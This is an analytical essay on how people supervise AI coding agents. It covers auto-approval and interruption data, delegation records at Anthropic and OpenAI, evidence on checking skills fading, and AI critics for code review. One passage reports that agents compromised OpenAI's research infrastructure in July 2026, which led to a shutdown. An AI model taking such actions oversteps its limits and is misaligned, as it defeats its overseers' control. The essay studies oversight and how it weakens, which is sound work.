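Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This may add little risk, since people who review every action still approve most dangerous commands.

But the interruption rate is weak evidence that users are watching the agent. A user who reviews each action before it runs can object by refusing it. After switching to auto-approval, they can object only by interrupting or by waiting until the agent finishes, so interruptions could rise even if they object no more often than before.

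Longer tasks would also produce more interruptions. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting one turn and is equally likely to interrupt at any point, the chance for a turn twice as long is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Experienced users who set tasks twice as long would therefore interrupt nearly twice as often without watching any more closely. Anthropic accepts that harder tasks may explain part of the increase.

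People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user gave missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. If those shares hold for experienced users, these users interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns, and nobody knows how many errors they let pass in the other 97%.

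The average auto-approval rate can rise even if no one changes their habits. Suppose 1,000 people try an agent. The 800 cautious users auto-approve 10% of their sessions and the 200 bold ones 60%, so the average is 20%. If only 100 cautious and 150 bold users stay long enough to reach 750 sessions, the average among them is 40%. The users who did reach 750 were certainly unusual, because the study appeared five months after the first of them signed up, so they must have started about five sessions a day, including weekends.

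Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may have just found the setting they wanted. Others may have been tired of clicking. Anthropic describes skipping all permission prompts as one of two ways users escape approval fatigue. Since August 2026, many newcomers have started with auto mode already on, so the same comparison would now be an even poorer measure of trust.

People may supervise complex tasks less closely than simple ones. Anthropic also examined software that other companies had built on Claude. It estimates that a person was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks probably contain more errors, but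 approving every step of one takes far longer. The figures are also shares of actions, not tasks, so they would barely reflect a day spent checking the result after a thousand unsupervised steps.

Sometimes the agent stops to ask the user a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. But in the public projects that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted more often than the agent asked. Which happens more often probably depends on the tasks and on what researchers count as a question.

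Anthropic concludes that models can handle more independence than users give them. It mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns against comparing that figure directly with the length of a turn. The estimate is for a 50% success rate, and a user who expects half of such tasks to fail has good reason to check the work before the model finishes.

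### Records from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic compared 200,000 of its staff's Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025 and found that staff handed over longer stretches of work in August.

| | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input (average per session) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| User's messages per session | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
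| Sessions that involved building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Sessions that involved design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

The last two rows show shares, not amounts of work. If total use doubled, a type of task whose share halved would still account for as many sessions as before. The number of actions is also an imperfect measure of trust, because a newer model may open more files or run more tests to do the same job.

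Anthropic reports that its staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the rising interruption rate among outside users, because a user can interrupt a larger share of turns and still intervene fewer times per session if the session has fewer turns.

Staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help or because they noticed fewer of its mistakes. The higher success rate favours the first explanation, but Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. A session with a mistake that both the user and Claude missed would count as a success.

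By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. This figure also relies partly on Claude's ratings.

OpenAI's researchers have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than researchers worked. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. According to The Rundown AI's summary of a second report, published in November, the average by October was 5.7 agent days per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once.

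Nobody can watch that much work closely. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising 5.7 agent days of work could give each hour of it about ten and a half minutes, compared with about 19 at August's level. Some of the agents' time may need no attention, such as while an experiment runs, but a researcher with several busy agents has to choose which to look at.

The agents also finished more tasks alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November report's estimates of how often the agents succeeded without human help.

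| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A researcher who relied on the overall average would check the monitoring too much and the code too little.

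OpenAI's September report found that people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

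Researchers at OpenAI also ask one another for technical help less often. OpenAI reports fewer posts in one of its main support channels and falling attendance at the sessions where teams helped colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Asking for help less often saves time, but it also means fewer colleagues see an experiment while something is wrong with it.

### Learning, better models and a changing mix

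Over the period these records cover, users gained experience, models improved, and the mix of users and tasks shifted. It matters which of these explains any drop in checking, because a better model can justify lighter checking, while greater familiarity with the same model may not. Checking could also drop overall because bolder users replaced cautious ones, even if no individual user's habits changed.

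Averages can't separate the three causes, because today's date is always the date when someone signed up plus the time they have been a user. Let *a* be the effect of a month's experience on auto-approval, *b* the effect of a month's improvement in the models, and *c* the difference between people who sign up a month apart. If all three effects are steady, records can show only two sums:

- Change per month among people who signed up together: *a* + *b*
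- Difference between people who signed up a month apart, once they have equal experience: *b* + *c*

Suppose auto-approval rises by three percentage points a month among people who joined together, and newcomers start at the same level whenever they join. Then *a* + *b* = 3 and *b* + *c* = 0. Learning alone would fit, with *a* = 3 and the others at zero. But the records would look the same if nobody learned, better models added three points a month, and each month's newcomers were three points less inclined to auto-approve than the previous month's (*a* = 0, *b* = 3, *c* = −3). That is plausible for a product that is spreading from enthusiasts to everyone else.

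Anthropic counted experience in sessions instead of months, so experience doesn't overlap exactly with calendar time. Of two people who joined on the same day, one may have completed 50 sessions and the other 500. But one is a light user and the other a heavy one, and they probably differed from the start.

A better test would follow the same people through the release of a new model. If their habits change within days, the new model is probably the cause. Gradual change between releases probably comes from learning or new kinds of work. Anthropic found that the longest Claude Code runs grew smoothly across releases. This is evidence that better models are not the only cause, though users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

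| Evidence | What it makes less likely | What could still explain the change |
|---|---|---|
| Longest Claude Code runs, September 2025 to January 2026 | An immediate response to each new model | Learning, a delayed response to new models, different users or tasks |
| Anthropic staff, February to August 2025 | An influx of users from outside the company | Learning, better models, different teams or tasks |
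| OpenAI agents' success rates, March to October 2026 | A shift towards shorter tasks | Better models, better choice of tasks, easier types of task |
| GitHub developers, 33 weeks in 2025 | Newcomers replacing earlier users | The new agent, learning, new projects |

OpenAI grouped tasks by length, which doesn't rule out a change in the type of task researchers delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve code for running models. If researchers go from delegating one monitoring task in five to one in two, overall success rises from 36% to 52% although the agents are no better. The Rundown AI notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the actual increase. Researchers' growing ambition would lower the success rate and hide some of the models' improvement.

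Models did improve. The same article reports that METR estimated Anthropic's progress on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A user who never adjusted their habits during that time would have checked a good deal of work that no longer needed it, though they couldn't have identified that work from benchmark results.

Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026), in *More Than Productivity?*, followed the same 2,305 GitHub developers for 33 weeks around the launch of GitHub Copilot's coding agent in May 2025, so newcomers can't account for the changes the study found. Delegation led developers to do more exploratory work without doing less routine work, and to take on higher-level roles in shared projects.

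Tang and colleagues attribute their results to agents freeing developers' attention for more demanding work. But GitHub's records show activity, not attention, and developers decide when to delegate, so someone might turn to an agent because they are starting an ambitious project. The results also cover what developers worked on, not whether anyone checked the agent's work more or less closely.

Experience with an agent is different from knowledge of the subject, although a user can gain both at the same time. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the field. Their sessions also succeeded more often, but experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. The study measured success by verifiable evidence, such as passing tests or committed work, so it could have missed errors that only an expert would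 notice.

### When a better AI makes people try less

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality to isolate the effect of a better AI. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but performed worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua attributes this to people putting in less effort when the AI is good.

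This seems to conflict with the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the most experienced radiologists were misled least by wrong suggestions. But experts can catch errors only if they look for them, and their accuracy drops more than other people's when they don't. The invented figures below show how an expert could do worst with the better AI. The weaker AI makes 20 errors in 100 cases and the better one makes 10.

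| | Errors left with the weaker AI | Errors left with the better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8 (catches 60%) | 9 (catches 10%) |
| Beginner | 17 (catches 15%) | 8.5 (catches 15%) |

The expert would have to catch at least 20% of the better AI's errors to do as well as before. The beginner catches few errors with either AI and so gets the full benefit of the improvement.

The recruiters may have reasonably chosen to check less. More harm can result from using a better AI even when its users correctly weigh the effort of checking against the harm from errors, and a bad hire may not affect the recruiter much. Or they may have meant to keep checking but failed, as people do when they search for rare targets. An employer would need a different remedy for each case, since rewarding accuracy would help with the first but might do little for wandering attention.

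A recruiter may never find out how a rejected candidate would have performed, while a programmer sees at least some of the agent's failures when the code breaks. Seeing those failures may keep programmers more alert than recruiters, but they will see fewer as models improve.

### Which boundaries have moved

AI users have relaxed control over some parts of their work more than others. The table compares evidence from 2025 and 2026 where both exist. Only the first row uses the same measure in both years, so the other rows show the general direction of change but not its size.

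| Part of the work | Earlier evidence | Later evidence | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 14.3% of Anthropic staff's sessions (February 2025) | 36.9% (August 2025) | Moved |
| Debugging | 12 developers called agents suitable, 8 unsuitable (Huang and colleagues, August to October 2025) | 61% of developers who work with AI use it to find and fix faults (Stack Overflow, 2026) | Probably moved |
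| Tests | 19 called agents suitable, 2 unsuitable (Huang and colleagues, 2025) | 53% allow high independence, the most for any activity (Wu and colleagues, August to September 2026) | Open early, still open |
| Design and planning | 13 called agents suitable, 23 unsuitable (Huang and colleagues, 2025) | 34% allow high independence, the least for any activity (Wu and colleagues, 2026) | AI contributes, people mostly decide |
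| Priorities | Staff keep strategic thinking for themselves (Anthropic, August 2025) | People set research priorities and judge which results to pursue (OpenAI, September 2026) | Held |
| Sensitive changes | None called agents suitable for high-stakes or private work, 8 unsuitable (Huang and colleagues, 2025) | 20% use AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems (Stack Overflow, 2026) | Mostly held |

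A task's share of AI use can fall even when people aren't delegating it less. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, while people used the tool more for running and deploying code, analysing data and writing documents. Other uses may have grown faster, or the code may have needed fewer repairs, but programmers probably didn't go back to doing the debugging themselves.

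It is less clear whether skilled users delegate planning. Planning's share of Anthropic staff's sessions rose almost tenfold in six months of 2025, yet in interviews that August, staff still described design as their own work. Both can be true if they discuss plans with Claude but make the decisions themselves. At OpenAI, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced in August 2026. That share may understate the agents' influence, since a one-page plan can determine weeks of coding.

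Skilled users have kept control over changes to live systems longer than they have kept control over the work that leads up to those changes. In one example from Anthropic that The Rundown AI describes, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer made the final decision but did none of the work that would normally inform it. Users may be starting to hand over deployment too, since they increasingly use Claude Code to deploy software, though deploying to a test server is much less risky than changing a system that customers depend on.

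Many users expect to hand over more work to AI. Anthropic (2026) linked survey responses to records of Claude use and found that expectations varied with how people used it. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that about 33% of the roughly 9,700 respondents thought AI could already handle 30–60% of their tasks, 14% said 60–90%, and about 4% said their whole job. The headline slightly overstates the result, because its half of users includes people who said as little as 30%. Far more respondents expected AI to handle at least 60% of their tasks within a year than thought it already could. Even when AI can handle a task, its work may still need checking.

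Limits on delegation can also become stricter again. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Researchers had to reorganise their work around the new limits, however much they had come to trust their own agents.

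## How the skill of checking fades

Delegating work may make people worse at checking it. People usually call this deskilling, which means losing an ability you once had because a machine now does the work that exercised it. But they often use the word for two other problems. A beginner who has always worked with AI may never gain the ability, and a skilled programmer may not know how a particular program works because an agent wrote it.

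Each of these lowers the catch rate for a different reason. Suppose an agent makes a mistake while building the button that deletes a customer record.

| Loss | Why the person misses the fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An expert loses a skill | They no longer think to look | They used to test whether ordinary users could delete records, but have got out of the habit |
| A beginner never gains it | They look but don't recognise the fault | They read the line that lets any user delete any record and see nothing wrong |
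| A competent person loses track of the work | They don't know what this program has to do | They don't know that the yearly accounts still need the deleted records |

People who no longer know a program well may regain that familiarity by spending an afternoon reading it, and people whose checking skill has lapsed may recover it with practice, but beginners have to learn the skill from the start. In each case, checking isn't worth the time if people catch too few errors, and those who stop checking also lose the practice it gave them.

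Some engineers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 worried about losing their skills. One was less afraid of losing the ability to do tasks alone than the ability to "safely use AI" for them. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that relying on Claude may erode. Bainbridge made much the same point about plant operators in 1983.

### Experts who lose a skill

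The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using software to mark suspicious growths. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, when doctors were getting used to the software.

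Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The study had no group of doctors who went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

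Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 (counting those with AI), which may have left doctors rushed or tired. According to Budzyń and colleagues, the number rose mainly because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. So the doctors may have replaced screening examinations with others rather than nearly doubling their workload. But the patients from the waiting lists may have differed from earlier ones in ways nobody recorded. The researchers didn't know why more than a third of all patients were examined.

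An earlier trial found that this software raised detection by about a fifth, so with the same doctors and similar patients, the rate on AI days should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%. Either adenomas were rarer or harder to find in the later period, or the doctors had become less observant both with and without AI, and the software made up only part of the difference. The results from AI days don't show which explanation is right.

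Osmani also doubted that doctors so experienced could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. That would lower the catch rate just as much, but doctors could probably reverse it faster. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest a more benign change, in which doctors spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's researchers wrote that they had meant to generate hypotheses, not to draw definitive conclusions, and called for rigorous trials.

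A larger Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Mori also worked on the earlier study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Given the statistical uncertainty, the lasting change could be anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

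Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the software, since it didn't improve their results.

A Japanese study makes the first explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a single centre for three years, during which half the examination rooms had AI. Like the Polish doctors, the centre's doctors examined patients both with and without AI during the same period, but their detection without AI did not decline. However, the doctors could have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could hide a loss. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues wrote that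 studies of deskilling differ too much for firm conclusions.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. A large, permanent loss of skill among experienced doctors now looks unlikely, but a smaller or temporary one is still quite possible.

### What time without practice does

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots on routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with varying amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots could still control the plane by hand and scan their instruments well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the plane's position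 without a map display.

Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like riding a bike and "tend to stick around" once learned well, whereas cognitive skill requires people to stop and think. Older research on flying similarly found that well-developed motor skills lasted, but pilots got markedly worse at carrying out procedures from memory, making calculations and keeping their bearings after only a few months without practice.

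Checking an agent's work is much closer to keeping track of a flight than to holding a plane level. If the comparison holds, a programmer who returns to manual work after a year may find that the skill of typing code comes back at once but the skill of tracing a fault does not. The ease of typing could mislead the programmer into feeling competent at both.

Skills fading from disuse is a much older problem than AI. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real, and that operators of automated systems may rarely need their manual skills. It cites work from as early as 1948 on how the length of a gap in practice affects a skill. But studies of long gaps without practice probably overstate how fast skills fade in people who work with AI, who still get some practice. A doctor who uses detection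 software still looks at the bowel every day, and a programmer who delegates still reads some code.

### Beginners who never gain the skill

The evidence about beginners is stronger because researchers can randomly assign who learns with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 mostly junior developers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The developers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the others worked without AI.

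Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. They had finished the earlier task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which required people to find and explain errors in code. Debugging is the skill on the quiz closest to checking an agent's work. In its summary of the trial, Anthropic suggests that the developers without AI learned debugging by making more errors and resolving them alone.

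The results varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
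| Delegated everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top half of the table scored an average of about 69%, slightly more than those who worked without AI, and the 12 in the bottom half averaged about 33%. Those who had the AI do the debugging were the slowest and learned the least. The two highest scorers worked almost exactly like the people who delegated everything, but asked about the code afterwards.

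These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach. Someone who learns quickly may also ask better questions, so the table doesn't prove that asking better questions would raise anyone else's score. The developers also took the quiz right after the task and used a chat assistant instead of an agent.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026), 55 computing students at the University of New South Wales did three short tasks in the programming language C with either ChatGPT-4.5 or ordinary web search. The researchers tested them again two days later.

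| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

Both groups forgot very little over the two days, so the gap came from what the ChatGPT users had never learned. A teacher who saw only the finished programs would have wrongly concluded that the ChatGPT users had learned more. Some of the gap may be because they spent about a third less time on the tasks. Bergh and colleagues also mention an earlier study of beginners learning Python, in which AI improved their code without significantly affecting what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

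Outside the laboratory, the change may appear among newcomers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined 10,419 competitive programmers and found a shift towards a style of practice that resembles working with AI. The shift came from newer groups of programmers rather than from established ones changing how they practised. The study inferred AI use from patterns of activity, so it can't show that AI caused the change. But if newcomers do practise differently, a company could maintain its experts' skills and still run short of reviewers when those experts retire.

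### Losing track of one piece of work

The students in New South Wales also had to recall a line of code from their own submission. Two days later, 41% of those who had used ChatGPT couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of those who had used web search. This suggests that the students who forgot would have to study their program again before changing it, though forgetting a line doesn't make them worse programmers.

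Professional developers describe the same problem. Some engineers at Anthropic said that work with Claude took longer because they had to make sense of code they hadn't written. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* struggled with changes as small as adjusting a font size for the same reason.

Another Anthropic engineer said that someone who tracks down a difficult fault by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but that this reading builds "a model of how the system works". That benefit is lost when Claude goes straight to the fault. A colleague used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details instantly in conversation, but now has to ask the AI.

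A programmer's familiarity with a program can fall quickly even if they forget nothing. Suppose a programmer knows all 10,000 lines of a program, and an agent then adds 1,000 lines a week, of which the programmer gets to know 300. After a year, the program has 62,000 lines and the programmer knows 25,600 of them, or 41%. They are as skilled as before and know more lines than they did, but most of the program is now unfamiliar to them. They may catch a fault within a new function and still miss the function's effect on code they have never read.

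Programmers have always had to work with other people's code, but the colleague who wrote it could usually explain why they wrote it that way. If an agent wrote the code, perhaps nobody has ever understood it. The agent can also explain the code, often well, but that explanation needs checking too.

### Reasons to worry less

One Anthropic engineer estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted from writing new code to reviewing and revising it. That much reviewing may not make someone better at it, because practice works best when people learn what they got wrong, and reviewers seldom hear about a missed error soon enough to learn from it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers did better after feedback on their mistakes, but experience with agents made no detectable difference.

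As AI improves, reviewers also get less practice at spotting faults and more at approving good code. A programmer who reviews 20 changes a week sees about four faulty ones a week if the agent errs 20% of the time, but about two every five weeks if it errs 2% of the time.

Some skills may no longer matter. Several Anthropic engineers compared the move to AI coding to earlier changes, such as the arrival of programming languages that manage memory automatically. One thought their skills were certainly fading but could return if needed. Another rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that coding will go back to how it was before AI.

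The comparison with programming languages is only partly reassuring. Most programmers could safely forget how to manage memory because the software that took over the job rarely gets it wrong. They still have good reason to check an agent, so they need to keep the skills that checking requires. A programmer can safely forget the exact spelling of a command, because the computer will reject a misspelled one, but not how to work out why a program loses records. As agents become more reliable, more skills may become safe to forget.

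AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI during a learning session did better on a later test where AI was not allowed. The session alone raised scores by about one standard deviation, and AI added roughly a quarter as much. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Some students broke the rules on the first test, but the benefit was still there when the researchers excluded them.

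*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that doctors trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained without it, but it included only six doctors. The seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found more polyps while they had AI and showed no significant gain or loss after they stopped using it.

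These results conflict less than they seem to, because the students with AI in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* were trying to learn, while Shen and Tamkin told their developers to work as fast as they could. Most people at work have a deadline, so their situation is usually closer to the developers'.

### Whether anyone has measured the fading of checking

None of these studies directly measured whether people get worse at checking AI's work. Researchers would have to test how many AI errors the same people catch before and after months of delegation, and compare them with people who kept working by hand. Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors found growths without AI, not how well they noticed the software's mistakes. Casner and colleagues measured flying skills. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest, but they tested what people had learned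 in about half an hour rather than whether an existing skill had faded.

Finding growths and finding an AI's mistakes are overlapping skills. A doctor who scans the bowel less thoroughly will probably miss more of the growths that the software fails to mark. But someone who works with the same AI for a year may get slower at the task itself while learning where the AI tends to fail, and so catch more of its errors.

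A proper study would need planted errors of equal difficulty at each test. Errors from ordinary work would be unsuitable because newer models may make subtler mistakes, which would lower the catch rate even if nobody's skill had changed. By a standard calculation, the study would need about 350 planted errors at each test, or ten for each of 35 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%. A big software company could easily run a study of this size, so it is surprising that such a basic figure is missing.

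### Keeping the skill

The obvious remedy is to do some work without AI. One Anthropic engineer occasionally works unaided on a task that Claude could certainly do, to stay sharp. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation.

The Polish study doesn't clearly support this remedy. After AI arrived, doctors did 47% of the examinations counted in the study without it. If AI caused the drop in detection, working unaided almost half the time didn't prevent it, although the drop might have been worse otherwise. The study gives no reason to schedule days without AI if something else caused the drop. The Norwegian doctors performed about as well after giving up AI as before they had it, which is encouraging but doesn't show that occasional practice would have had the same effect.

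Airlines have relied for decades on practice to maintain pilots' manual skills. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that most pilots fly by hand for part of each flight and have to do manual exercises in simulators. Even so, 43% of pilots in a 1998 Australian survey said their manual skills had declined since they started flying more automated planes. The pilots studied by Casner and colleagues did well at hand-flying and worse at keeping track of the flight, which suggests that airlines may have been concentrating on the skill that fades less. Pilots who fly by hand with the map display on get no practice at navigating without it.

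Programmers therefore have reason to be selective about which work they do by hand. Typing out a routine form probably does little for their ability to check code. It would make more sense to track down a fault without the agent now and then, or to predict what an unfamiliar function does before running it. Nobody has tested whether either exercise helps programmers catch a larger share of errors.

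Practice can be worthwhile even if it helps only a little. In the cost model, the delete button takes 60 minutes by hand and an average of 41.5 with a checked agent, so doing one such task unaided each week takes an extra 18.5 minutes. Suppose this practice keeps the programmer's catch rate at 70% when it would otherwise fall to 60%. That saves an average of 0.2 × 0.1 × 225 = 4.5 minutes per checked task, so the practice saves more time than it takes if they check at least five tasks a week. A programmer who has stopped checking doesn't save this time, even if customers would be safer with someone around who could still check.

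There is better evidence for changing how beginners use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, in which a plain GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A GPT-4 tutor with extra instructions and guardrails largely avoided that harm. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while the AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. This reverses the usual division of labour, because the person does the work and the AI checks it.

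Making AI slightly less convenient may also help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomly varied how much it cost people to request AI help with logic puzzles. When help cost less, people requested it more often, and their later unaided scores rose by 1.32 points, compared with 1.66 when it cost more and 1.95 when there was no AI help. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and few employers would pay for AI and then discourage staff from using it.

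Some teams instead have senior engineers teach beginners to check AI's work. *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Adrian Harwood, who leads research software engineering at the University of Manchester, where junior engineers never work on a project alone. Senior colleagues review their code, including the parts AI wrote, and teach them "how to police the tool". This gives beginners the feedback that ordinary reviewing lacks. Such teaching may be getting rarer elsewhere. A senior engineer at Anthropic said that junior colleagues now bring fewer questions because they ask Claude.

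Van de Sande and colleagues also propose that hospitals track doctors' performance with and without AI separately. A combined figure can rise while unaided skill falls, because the software makes up for the lost skill until it fails or is unavailable. Software teams could similarly have reviewers look for planted errors without AI every few months.

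## What these habits mean for human oversight of stronger AI

Practice and planted errors can keep people good at checking work they understand, but help much less with work that no reviewer could judge alone, such as a long argument in an unfamiliar field. Research on scalable oversight addresses this problem. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's automated code reviewer, Trębacz describes the goal as making people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

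People can struggle to review AI work because it is too hard to judge or because there is too much of it. A programmer may understand every change an agent makes but receive 400 a day, or may receive only one and be unable to tell whether it is right. Most laboratory research deals with difficulty, but working developers complain at least as much about volume.

### An AI critic for a human judge

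In the simplest method, one AI produces an answer, a second AI lists specific faults in it, and a person checks the list before judging the answer. This helps when a fault is easier to confirm than to find. For example, a programmer may never think to test refunds, but if the second AI reports that the code ignores them, one test will show whether it does.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained such a critic at OpenAI. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic to write critiques that would receive high ratings. The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each answer.

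The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone but reported fewer false ones, so their main contribution was to filter out false alarms.

OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday use that can open the whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in a post with the same title as the talk, explain that they let it miss slightly more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since programmers bypass a noisy tool. They want each comment to be worth the trouble of reading it:

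value of a comment = (chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of verifying it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, every comment takes five minutes to verify, and a wrong one wastes another ten. A comment is then worth showing only if it has at least a 21% chance of being right, so the AI reviewer should not report a possible bug that has a 20% chance of being real. That makes sense for a tool people use all day, but it also means that some code will pass without comment even though the reviewer found a possible bug in it. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

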